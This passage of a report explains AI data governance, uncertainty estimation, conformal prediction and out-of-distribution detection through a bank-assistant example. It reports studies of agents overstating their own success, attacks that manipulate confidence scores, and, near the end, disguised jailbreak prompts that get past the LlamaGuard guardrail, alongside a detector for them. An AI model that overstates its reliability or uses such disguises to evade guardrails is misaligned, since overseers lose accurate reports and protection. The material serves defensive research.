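A complete log is also another copy of the customer's data. RAND recommends backups that nobody can alter, especially for logs, but such backups make it harder to delete personal information. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest storing hashes and references to the retrieved passages instead of full text. The bank would keep the text only if the system blocked the request or sent it to a person for review, or if the answer became an official record. But hashes don't always hide the original. Card numbers, for example, follow a fixed format, so someone could hash the possible numbers until one matched.

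A retention limit sets how long each copy may exist. In Darapaneni and colleagues' example policy for an insurance company's assistant, conversation history lasts 30 days and cached answers last no more than seven. Facts in the assistant's long-term memory last 180 days, and each use extends that period. These limits are not legal requirements.

Suppose the bank later has to delete the customer's dispute. Removing it from the main database leaves behind the passages and embeddings in the index and any cached answers, summaries and training files. The bank can find these only if it has recorded which copies came from which customer, and according to Darapaneni and colleagues, most organisations don't keep such a record. Before reusing or discarding a drive, the bank should erase it securely, for example by overwriting the data or destroying the encryption key.

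Deleting all these copies doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. Researchers are developing machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the model from scratch. Darapaneni and colleagues regard it as research that organisations can't yet rely on, so they recommend a default ban on fine-tuning language models with personal data.

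That rule suits the assistant, which can look up the customer's details when it needs them, but the fraud classifier has to learn from customers' payments. The bank can mask customers' identities, remove deleted records from the training set and retrain the classifier regularly. Lineage records would show which older versions were trained on the deleted data, so the bank could retire those versions.

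### Information that an AI system creates

AI systems also create information that nobody collected. The assistant might infer from the complaint that the customer is short of money and remember this for future conversations. Darapaneni and colleagues divide information into seven states: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. For each state, an organisation needs to establish where the information came from and decide how to judge its accuracy, whether it may be used and how long to keep it. Remembered information often has no retention limit because nobody chose to store it.

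Darapaneni and colleagues also divide an AI system into eight layers. The first is source data, the main concern of traditional data governance. The others are retrieval, the model, memory, the agent's reasoning, its tools, its decisions and actions, and the new data those actions produce. If the assistant refunds the £240, for example, the bank might use the record of that refund to train its next fraud classifier. A mistaken refund could then lead to more mistakes, so the bank should mark which records an AI system created.

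Most of the assistant's outputs don't need permanent records. Darapaneni and colleagues would treat an output as a record if the system stores it outside the conversation or sends it to someone who did not request it, or if someone relies on it for a decision. This scheme is their proposal, not an established standard, but it can help an organisation find copies and inferences that a list of its databases would miss.

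### Official guidance and Article 10

The 2025 guidance is not legally binding. It is intended for defence companies, US federal agencies, and owners and operators of national security systems and critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). Most of its ten practices are established security measures, but two of its suggestions about data poisoning are weak.

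One defence against poisoning is to add enough clean data to outnumber a small set of poisoned examples, but later experiments by Souly and colleagues undermine it. The agencies also suggest a way to distinguish an attack from data drift, the gradual change in real-world data after training. They say that slow changes are more likely to be drift and sudden ones an attack. But a fraud ring could deliberately change its payments slowly, so the bank shouldn't assume that a gradual change is harmless.

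The closest successor, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), covers the whole AI supply chain and lists data among the things an organisation has to protect, along with models, software, hardware and outside services. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), the March 2026 version expands an earlier publication and has the support of agencies in Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In April, the NSA (2026) and other agencies published separate guidance on AI agents.

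The European Union's AI Act will require some data governance for high-risk systems once those rules take effect. The Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but makes an exception for fraud detection, so the rules would apply to a bank's credit-scoring model but not to its fraud classifier.

The European Commission's *Article 10*, as amended in July 2026, requires developers of high-risk systems to have suitable practices for choosing, collecting, labelling and cleaning the data they use for training and testing. These practices must cover where the data came from and, for personal data, the original reason for collecting it. Developers must also look for gaps and harmful biases, including biases that could grow when a system's outputs influence its future inputs. If a system involves no training, these rules apply only to its test data.

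Article 10 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The Commission's summary leaves out "to the best extent possible" and describes the data simply as free of errors, a standard few large datasets could meet.

The duty to look for bias can conflict with data minimisation. A bank that holds no data about ethnicity will struggle to check whether its credit model treats ethnic groups differently. *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data* (ai-act-law.eu), a new article, allows developers of high-risk systems to use such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective, and they must meet further conditions.

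Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not mention hashes, signatures or deletion. A dataset could meet the article's quality requirements at its last review and then be poisoned before training starts. The Act covers cybersecurity separately in Article 15, while the right to have personal data deleted comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

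## Can a model signal when its answer should not be trusted?

Good data governance can't make a model right every time, and a wrong answer often looks just like a right one. *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 30 engineers, data scientists and researchers about problems with models in working products. The most common problem, listed by 19 of them, was silent failure, in which a model gives a wrong result without any error or warning. Uncertainty estimation is meant to provide that warning by measuring how far to trust each answer.

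### Noise and missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty arises when a model's inputs don't contain enough information to determine the answer. For example, a thief and a cardholder might each spend £60 at the same supermarket on a Saturday afternoon. If the fraud classifier receives only the amount, time, merchant and location, extra training won't help it tell the two payments apart. The best score it can give is the share of such payments that turn out to be fraud. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as when the classifier has too few examples of payments made with a newly launched card. More examples would help in that case.

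Noise and gaps in knowledge need different remedies, and a score of 0.5 on its own doesn't show which one applies. To reduce noise, the bank needs another fact about each payment, such as whether the customer's phone was near the shop. To fill a gap in knowledge, it needs more labelled examples, and until it has them a person can check the unfamiliar payments.

Language models can misjudge uncertainty even when they have the facts they need to estimate it. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person would die, given only the person's sex and current age. The models also stated the probability that each guess was correct to within a given number of years, and the researchers checked these probabilities against official US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence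 was 34.2 per cent, while the true probability was 9.6 per cent.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose the bank's assistant answers 200 questions about the bank's terms. It gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence, and 80 of them are correct. It gives the other 100 with 60 per cent confidence, and 60 are correct. The assistant is calibrated at 60 per cent and overconfident at 90 per cent. The expected calibration error averages the two gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

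(100/200) × |0.90 − 0.80| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05

Calibration alone doesn't show which answers are wrong. The assistant answered 140 of the 200 questions correctly, so if it had given every answer a confidence of 70 per cent, its calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have told which 60 answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

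The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer given with 90 per cent confidence adds 0.01 to the total, while a wrong one at the same confidence adds 0.81. Lower scores are better, and stating the true probability gives the lowest score on average.

### Probabilities, ensembles and repeated answers

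The confidence estimate that needs the least computation uses probabilities the model already produces. A classifier converts its raw scores into probabilities, and the highest can serve as its confidence. This confidence is often too high. Temperature scaling corrects it by dividing the raw scores by a constant that developers fit on held-out examples. The correction keeps the labels in the same order, so the classifier's answer doesn't change.

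A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, but companies often don't reveal these probabilities to customers. Software can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this percentage is only more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right. Experiments can test whether the percentage is useful anyway.

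An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, for example from different random starting weights. If five fraud classifiers all score a payment close to 0.5, they all rate it as ambiguous, which suggests noise. If their scores range from 0.05 to 0.95, the training data have not determined the answer, which suggests missing knowledge. The average could be 0.5 in both cases. Five models cost about five times as much to train and run as one, and they may share the same gaps.

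Agreement between models from different companies can mislead too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading language models predict whether they could solve each of 100 programming tasks. All three predictions matched on 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct.

A language model can phrase one answer in many ways, so the probability of any particular wording may be low even when the meaning is not in doubt. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing meanings. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect invented answers. Software puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The software then computes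 −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

Suppose a customer asks how long she has to dispute a payment, and the software collects ten answers. If seven give 120 days, two give 60 and one gives 30, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten agree, it is zero. The method takes ten times as much computation as a single answer, and it misses any mistake that the model repeats in every answer, as it may if it has learned the wrong deadline.

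### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the bank's classifier sorts disputed payments into fraud, merchant error and genuine payment, and the bank wants the set to omit the right label in no more than 5 per cent of cases.

*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) describes a common version of the method. The bank sets aside 999 past disputes with known outcomes as calibration cases and does not use them for training. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so a high score means the classifier did badly. The bank then sorts the 999 scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (999 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 950 as its threshold.

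If the 950th smallest score is 0.80, the set for a new dispute includes every label with a probability of at least 0.20. When the classifier gives fraud a probability of 0.93, the set contains only fraud. When it gives fraud 0.70, merchant error 0.25 and genuine payment 0.05, the set contains both fraud and merchant error, and an employee has to decide between them.

The threshold works because ranking the new dispute with the calibration cases gives 1,000 places, and its score is equally likely to take any of them if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The score therefore has a 950 in 1,000 chance of falling at or below the threshold. This holds however inaccurate the classifier is (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025, *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*), although a poor classifier produces larger and less useful sets.

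The 5 per cent target is an average over all disputes. If merchant errors make up 4 per cent of them, the sets could omit the right label for every merchant error and still meet the target. The bank can prevent this by computing a separate threshold for each label, but it then needs enough calibration cases of each kind. The guarantee also fails when new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, which can happen when customers change their spending habits or an attacker designs a case to mislead the classifier.

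### Turning the estimate into a control

An uncertainty estimate protects people only if a high value triggers some action. The assistant could decline to answer, which is safe but unhelpful. The bank's software could run a second check, perhaps with a more capable model, or pass the case to an employee. Abdelkader and colleagues propose that models report problems through the status codes that web software already uses, so a program can react to an invalid input or a suspected attack without interpreting a sentence.

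The bank can set the threshold by comparing costs. Suppose checking an answer costs £3 of an employee's time and always catches any mistake, while an uncorrected mistake costs £60. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 3/60, or 5 per cent, so the software should escalate any answer with confidence below 95 per cent.

This calculation depends on calibration. If the assistant states 97 per cent confidence for a group of answers, the software will let them through at an expected cost of £1.80 each. If only 85 per cent of them are correct, the real cost is £9 each, three times the cost of checking each one. The bank should therefore compare stated confidence with actual accuracy on its own questions before it chooses a threshold, and repeat the comparison whenever the supplier changes the model.

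### How well language models predict their own errors

On most question sets, a language model's stated confidence is a fair guide to whether its answer is right, but many models are overconfident. Across all their tests, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence averaged 88 per cent and accuracy averaged 79 per cent. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, and underconfident on easy ones. This makes stated confidence less useful as a control, because errors are most common on hard tasks. Among the models tested, which dated from 2024 and 2025, those that reasoned at length before answering were much better calibrated on the questions about life expectancy.

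Newer models can signal when their answers are unreliable, but some do it much better than others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and always stating 25 per cent confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test.

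Agents have to judge a long series of actions instead of one answer. Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then gave each proposed solution to a second agent built on the same model. The second agent estimated the probability that the solution worked. In another version, they told it to look for bugs first.

| Model | Actual success (%) | Predicted success (%) | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
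|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 73 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 77 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

With ordinary review, 72 per cent of the failed solutions received a predicted success rate of at least 70 per cent. A company that accepted every solution with a prediction that high would have accepted most of the failures. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the 72 per cent to 45 per cent, at roughly twice the cost. The changes in AUROC were too small to be reliable with only 100 tasks.

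Simple recalibration almost eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error. The researchers used the results to fit a formula that converted each stated probability into a more realistic one. But the formula kept the estimates in the same order, so the reviewer was still barely better than chance at telling good solutions from bad.

Research agents, which search the web to answer difficult questions, gave a much better signal. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on three sets of questions and had the agent state its confidence at every step. The confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. For two of the models, the researchers also compared the answers from eight separate runs using a version of semantic entropy, which scored between 0.78 and 0.84 and beat stated confidence only on a set of expert-level questions.

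The tasks may explain the difference from the programming results. A research agent can check whether a person it has found matches every clue in the question, while a programming agent may be unable to find the hidden test that its solution will fail. The two studies also used different models, and Kaddour and colleagues used a separate reviewer.

The timing of the estimate also matters. Halfway through a run, none of the measures that Li and colleagues tested had an average AUROC above 0.60. Agents often abandoned the line of search that an early estimate was based on. Restarting after a run ended with low confidence worked better than interrupting a run. By the same reasoning, the bank should measure the assistant's confidence after the assistant has read all the documents and just before it issues a refund.

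For small models, token probabilities may be a better measure than stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights state close to maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better. A model's activations can also contain information about accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that estimates accuracy from the activations and adjusts the model's internal processing so that the stated confidence matches the estimate. This greatly reduced the calibration error, but it requires access to the model's internal state.

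### What detailed scores give away

A thief who can see the fraud score can use it to find changes that bring a payment closer to approval. According to OWASP, this kind of search typically takes thousands of queries when the attacker knows nothing about the model. The attacker learns more from each query when the score is detailed.

Confidence scores can also reveal whose data the bank used for training, because models are often more confident about examples they were trained on. In membership inference, an attacker submits a known person's record and treats unusually high confidence as evidence that the model was trained on it. If the bank had trained the model only on customers in financial difficulty, a correct inference would reveal that the person was one of them.

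OWASP suggests obscuring confidence scores by rounding them, replacing them with broad ranges or removing them. It makes an exception for uses such as medical decision support, where people need the information, but recommends giving them no more detail than the task requires. OWASP acknowledges that an attacker can estimate hidden confidence by varying an input until the answer changes. Some forms of membership inference need only the final answer, and an attacker who practises on a similar model may not need to query the bank's model at all. Hiding scores slows an attack, especially alongside rate limits, but it is weak protection on its own.

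It also disadvantages honest users. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski cite research in which prediction sets helped people make faster and more accurate decisions. The bank can avoid much of this disadvantage by giving different people different levels of detail. An employee who reviews payments can see the full score, while the cardholder needs to know only that the bank has held the payment. Customers who use the assistant need more detail because they act on its answers. A warning that a dispute deadline may be wrong would help them far more than it would help an attacker.

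Both systems inevitably reveal some of their uncertainty. A held payment shows that its score was above the threshold, and anyone can ask the assistant how sure it is.

### Manipulating the estimate

An attacker who can change the input can change the uncertainty estimate along with the answer. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) used automated searches to find small wording changes and short strings of extra words that lowered a model's stated confidence. Average stated confidence fell by up to 30 per cent, and many answers changed. Most of the defences they tried had little effect or made the problem worse. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, so their figures may not apply to current models.

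Because low confidence leads to more checks, an attacker who lowers the model's confidence could overwhelm the bank's reviewers with ordinary cases. To get a false refund approved, the attacker would need to raise confidence, which Obadinma and Zhu did not try to do. A convincing document might be enough to do that. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks, an agent put the chance of success at 45 per cent before anyone had attempted a solution. A reviewing agent that saw a plausible but faulty solution put it at 82 per cent.

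Conformal prediction is vulnerable to attack despite its guarantee. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski show that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can sharply reduce how often the set contains the right label. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes another attack, which leaves the right label in the set but adds so many others that the set is useless. An attacker might also poison the calibration cases. For example, the fraud ring's undisputed payments could end up among those cases with the label "genuine" and shift the threshold.

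Robust versions of conformal prediction extend the guarantee to any change in the input up to a chosen size, but they produce larger prediction sets. Earlier methods needed about 10,000 randomly altered copies of each input to keep those sets reasonably small. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced this to about 150 on a standard dataset of small images. Qian and Xing instead attack the calibration cases, which brings the error rate close to its target if the real attack is about as strong as theirs.

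Both approaches require the defender to assume a limit on what the attacker can change. Researchers can state such a limit for the pixels of an image. But it is hard to define one for a card payment, because a thief can choose a different shop, amount and time, or for an invoice, because it can contain any text.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using uncertainty estimates to support decisions, not to guarantee safety. The bank can therefore add a check when the assistant's confidence is low, but it should never remove one because confidence is high. If refunds above £500 need an employee's approval, the payment software should require it even when the assistant's stated confidence is 99 per cent.

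## How does out-of-distribution detection work, and how well?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs unlike a model's training data, whereas uncertainty estimation assesses the model's answers. Test results are a poor guide to how a model will handle OOD inputs. In the survey by Abdelkader and colleagues, 17 of the 30 participants listed OOD data among their main problems with deployed models, just behind silent failure. They also rated the term as one of the harder ones to understand and explain to colleagues.

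### What counts as out of distribution

*OpenOOD* (2022), a standard benchmark, defines out-of-distribution detection as detecting inputs from a different distribution than the training data. It leaves the definition of that distribution to each application.

An OOD input doesn't always lead to a mistake. The bank's fraud classifier may correctly approve the first payment with a new kind of card, and it may misjudge a supermarket payment much like thousands in its training data. A rare input isn't always OOD either. If the training data include a few purchases of grand pianos, the next one is an outlier from the same distribution. An anomaly detector looks for outliers whether or not the distribution has changed. Whether an input is OOD also doesn't determine whether it is malicious. A tourist's first payment in Peru may be OOD and honest, while a thief who copies the cardholder's habits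 makes payments that look normal.

Researchers call the task novelty detection when the training data have only one class, such as genuine payments. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a special case of OOD detection.

A new input can differ from the training data in two ways. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the classes the model knows, so every label it could give is wrong. In a covariate shift, one of the known labels is right but the input looks different, as when a customer photographs an invoice instead of scanning it. The bank would usually prefer a model that handles the photograph to a detector that rejects it. Benchmarks also separate near-OOD data, which belong to new classes but resemble the training data, from far-OOD data, which belong to new classes and look obviously different.

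### Three scores

Most detectors reduce an input to one number and compare it with a threshold. The simplest number is the maximum softmax probability, the highest probability that a classifier gives to any label. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that it tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, but it isn't the literal chance that an input is normal. In their test, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average maximum probability of 91 per cent. It usually gave real digits an even higher one, so the score could still separate most of the noise from the digits.

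The energy score uses the raw scores, or logits, that the classifier turns into probabilities. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −T log Σ exp(f<sub>i</sub>(x)/T)

where f<sub>i</sub>(x) is the logit for label i and T is a constant, here 1. Lower energy means a more familiar input. Suppose the bank's classifier of disputed payments produces the logits 5, 1 and 0 for one dispute and 10, 6 and 5 for another. The highest probability is 0.976 in both cases, because the conversion to probabilities depends only on the differences between logits. The energies are about −5.0 and −10.0, so the energy score treats the second dispute as much more familiar.

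With T = 1, the logarithm of the highest probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Training usually lowers the energy of familiar examples and raises their largest logit, so adding the two cancels part of the useful difference. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a classifier was trained on small photos of animals and vehicles. Its highest probability was 1.0 for a familiar photo and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. However, ordinary training does not prevent an unfamiliar input from producing a large logit and therefore a low energy.

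Mahalanobis distance uses features, the activations just before the classifier's final layer. Developers first calculate the average features μ<sub>c</sub> of the training examples in each class. They also calculate a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The squared distance of a new input with features z is

D(x) = min<sub>c</sub> (z − μ<sub>c</sub>)<sup>⊤</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (z − μ<sub>c</sub>)

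The formula finds the nearest class and gives less weight to differences in features that normally vary a lot. Suppose a class has an average of zero on two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. An input four units away on the first feature scores 4²/1² = 16, while one four units away on the second scores 4²/4² = 1.

Lee and colleagues introduced this score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Their full method makes a tiny change to the input that moves it towards the nearest class before measuring the distance at every layer. A small classifier then combines the results.

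### Thresholds and error rates

Developers can set the threshold without any OOD examples. The bank could compute the energies of 1,000 past disputes, sort them and flag any new dispute with a higher energy than the 950th, much as it would set a conformal threshold. If the 950th energy is −6.2, the detector flags the dispute at −5.0 and accepts the one at −10.0. About 5 per cent of future disputes of the usual kind will raise a false alarm. The threshold alone doesn't show what share of OOD disputes the detector will catch.

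Research papers report the share of OOD inputs that a detector misses as "FPR95", measured with the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of normal inputs. The name is confusing because the papers count normal inputs as "positive", so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts as normal. Security teams would call FPR95 the miss rate at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, and "miss rate" has that meaning below. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that the detector rates a random OOD input as less familiar than a random normal one.

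Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks with a false positive rate of 5 per cent. It catches 95 attacks but also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 ordinary requests, so only about one alert in 530 is an attack. If each alert takes three minutes to review, the service needs more than 300 people working eight hours a day. For half the alerts to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 while the detector still caught 95 per cent of attacks.

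This detector would have an excellent AUROC, about 0.99 if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much more common than the other. They also report results based on precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of targets the detector catches. In the example, precision is 0.19 per cent and recall is 95 per cent.

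Such a detector can still be useful if each alert triggers a response that takes little effort, such as an automatic second check. The daily total is useful too, since a jump from 50,000 alerts to 80,000 would suggest that something had changed, even if nobody read the alerts.

### Benchmark results

Researchers usually build a test by treating one dataset as normal and other datasets that share no classes with it as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) reports results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain much smaller pictures in 10 and 100 classes. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists CIFAR-100 and another set of small photos as the near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, and the far-OOD data it lists include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures.

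The table combines results from two papers. *AOE* (2026) reports averages for maximum softmax probability. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to compare each image with the names of known classes and with "negative texts" that describe other things.

| Normal data | OOD data | Method | AUROC | Miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
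| CIFAR-10 | Near, average | Highest probability | 0.88 | 48.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far, average | Highest probability | 0.91 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near, average | Highest probability | 0.80 | 54.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far, average | Highest probability | 0.78 | 58.7 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near: NINCO, photos of other classes | CLIP with negative texts | 0.84 | 60.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far: textures | CLIP with negative texts | 0.97 | 18.2 |

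Even the newer method missed three in five near-OOD photos. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it missed none of the handwritten digits but 37 per cent of the images from CIFAR-100. A high average over several datasets can hide a serious weakness. When CIFAR-100 was the normal data, maximum softmax probability detected far-OOD data slightly less well than near-OOD data, because an image that looks obviously different to a person may still produce a confident prediction.

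The ranking of methods also changes with the data. Liu and colleagues found that replacing maximum softmax probability with the energy score cut the average miss rate on CIFAR-10 from 51 to 33 per cent, but raised average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919 and lowered it on two of the six OOD datasets. In *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026), the older method CoOp has an AUROC of 0.92 on one set of photos and 0.73 on NINCO. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that several existing methods are strongly biased towards particular datasets, and that its own method is not the best on every dataset.

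Some tests also include known classes in an unfamiliar form. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) adds altered versions of ImageNet to the normal data, so a detector must accept a drawing or a blurred photo of a known class while rejecting new classes. This test is closer to what the bank needs when customers start photographing their invoices.

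### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores can't fix the underlying problem. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs learns whatever separates cats from dogs. Training doesn't require it to learn what separates both from aeroplanes, so it may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog. Softmax and energy scores reflect how strongly the classifier supports the labels it was trained on, and Mahalanobis distance reflects how unusual the input's features are, but none of these directly measures whether the input came from outside the training distribution.

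To show how features can fail, Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the in-distribution images with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than chance, because the network had not learned the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

They then measured how well any feature-based method could do by training a separate classifier on ImageNet networks' features for both normal and OOD images. This gave the classifier information a real detector wouldn't have, but it still could not fully separate the two on the harder datasets. In other cases, the features contained the necessary information, but the distance formula mixed it with irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, combinations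 that helped detect one kind of OOD image often made detection of another kind worse, so a developer who doesn't know which kind will arrive can't choose them in advance.

Uncertainty scores lead to different errors. Many ImageNet photos contain several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier's confidence is low, even though the photos are in-distribution. Uncertainty scores separated these photos from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers also gave many OOD images confident labels. Across 14 models, the common uncertainty scores missed more than 60 per cent of OOD images on average.

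Li and colleagues found the same weakness in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3 per cent accurate on its usual data, but the scores failed to flag at least 92 per cent of examples from two other datasets. One of those datasets, SNLI, has the same task with different sentences. A model might answer many of its questions correctly, so failing to flag them is less worrying than failing to flag a task the model can't do.

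The usual remedies help in some cases and cause new problems in others:

- **Training with outliers.** Developers can train a model to be uncertain about a collection of OOD examples. Liu and colleagues reduced the average miss rate on CIFAR-10 to 3.3 per cent by fine-tuning with a large set of web images. But in an experiment by Li and colleagues, a related method cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered versions of images from the known classes.
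- **An "anything else" class.** Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but failed on hamsters and mice.
- **Ensembles.** Disagreement between models shrinks as they receive more normal training data. Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of signal can become weaker just as the developer's data improve.

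Another remedy is to model how common each kind of input is and flag the rare ones. Li and colleagues give a simple example of how this can fail. Normal measurements follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD measurements follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A measurement of −2 is about 400 times more likely to be normal than OOD, while a measurement of 1 is equally likely to be either. But among normal data, 1 is over four times as common as −2, so a detector that flags rare values would flag −2 first.

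The criticism is strongest when OOD inputs could be anything. If the bank knows what kind to expect, such as invoices in a language the assistant doesn't support, it can collect examples and train an ordinary classifier. Li and colleagues accept this solution when the examples are representative of later inputs.

### What can be learned from normal data alone?

Theory explains why detectors need such assumptions. In an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm trained only on normal examples can approach the best possible detector for every pair of normal and OOD distributions, however many examples it receives. The most obvious obstacle is overlap between the two distributions, as with the £60 supermarket payment that a cardholder or a thief could equally have made.

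Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible even when no input could be both normal and OOD. Any finite set of normal examples leaves gaps, and infinitely many patterns of normal and OOD data fit the same examples.

Detection becomes possible if normal and OOD data are separated by a known minimum distance. A detector can then accept every input within that distance of a normal training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as it gets more normal examples. If the range of normal data is also limited, Garov and Chaudhuri can say in advance how many examples are enough. Without that limit, the detector still improves, but no single number of examples is enough for every case. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results when the frequency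 of either normal or OOD inputs changes smoothly from one input to the next.

These results are consistent with detectors performing better on most far-OOD data. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable when images clearly differ in subject and style from the training images, but conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere. A bank can't assume a minimum distance between fraudulent and genuine payments, because the two overlap.

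### Unknown jailbreaks as OOD prompts

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies OOD detection to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model break its rules. The researchers worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer assistant resembles the bank's. Companies often protect assistants with a guardrail, a separate classifier that blocks unsafe prompts before they reach the assistant. LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guardrail, blocked 72 per cent of 100 unsafe prompts written in plain language. When the researchers disguised the same prompts in each of three ways, it blocked 50, 20 and 12 per cent respectively.

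AdaptiveGuard is a much smaller guardrail built on GPT-2, an old language model with 137 million weights. Yang and colleagues trained it to distinguish 6,905 safe prompts from 12,233 unsafe ones, all shorter than 100 characters. They also used 17,176 known jailbreaks to teach it to separate ordinary prompts from OOD ones. AdaptiveGuard classifies a new prompt as OOD if its Mahalanobis distance to both the safe and the unsafe class exceeds the 99th percentile of the distances in the training data.

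They tested detection on 1,050 jailbreaks, made by disguising unsafe prompts in ten ways, and 954 ordinary prompts. The ordinary prompts included 640 unsafe requests in plain language, because the detector was meant to recognise unfamiliar forms, not judge harm. Recall was 95.5 per cent and precision 96.8 per cent, a better balance than the energy score achieved. A later part of the paper reports 992 detected jailbreaks, which would make recall 94.5 per cent.

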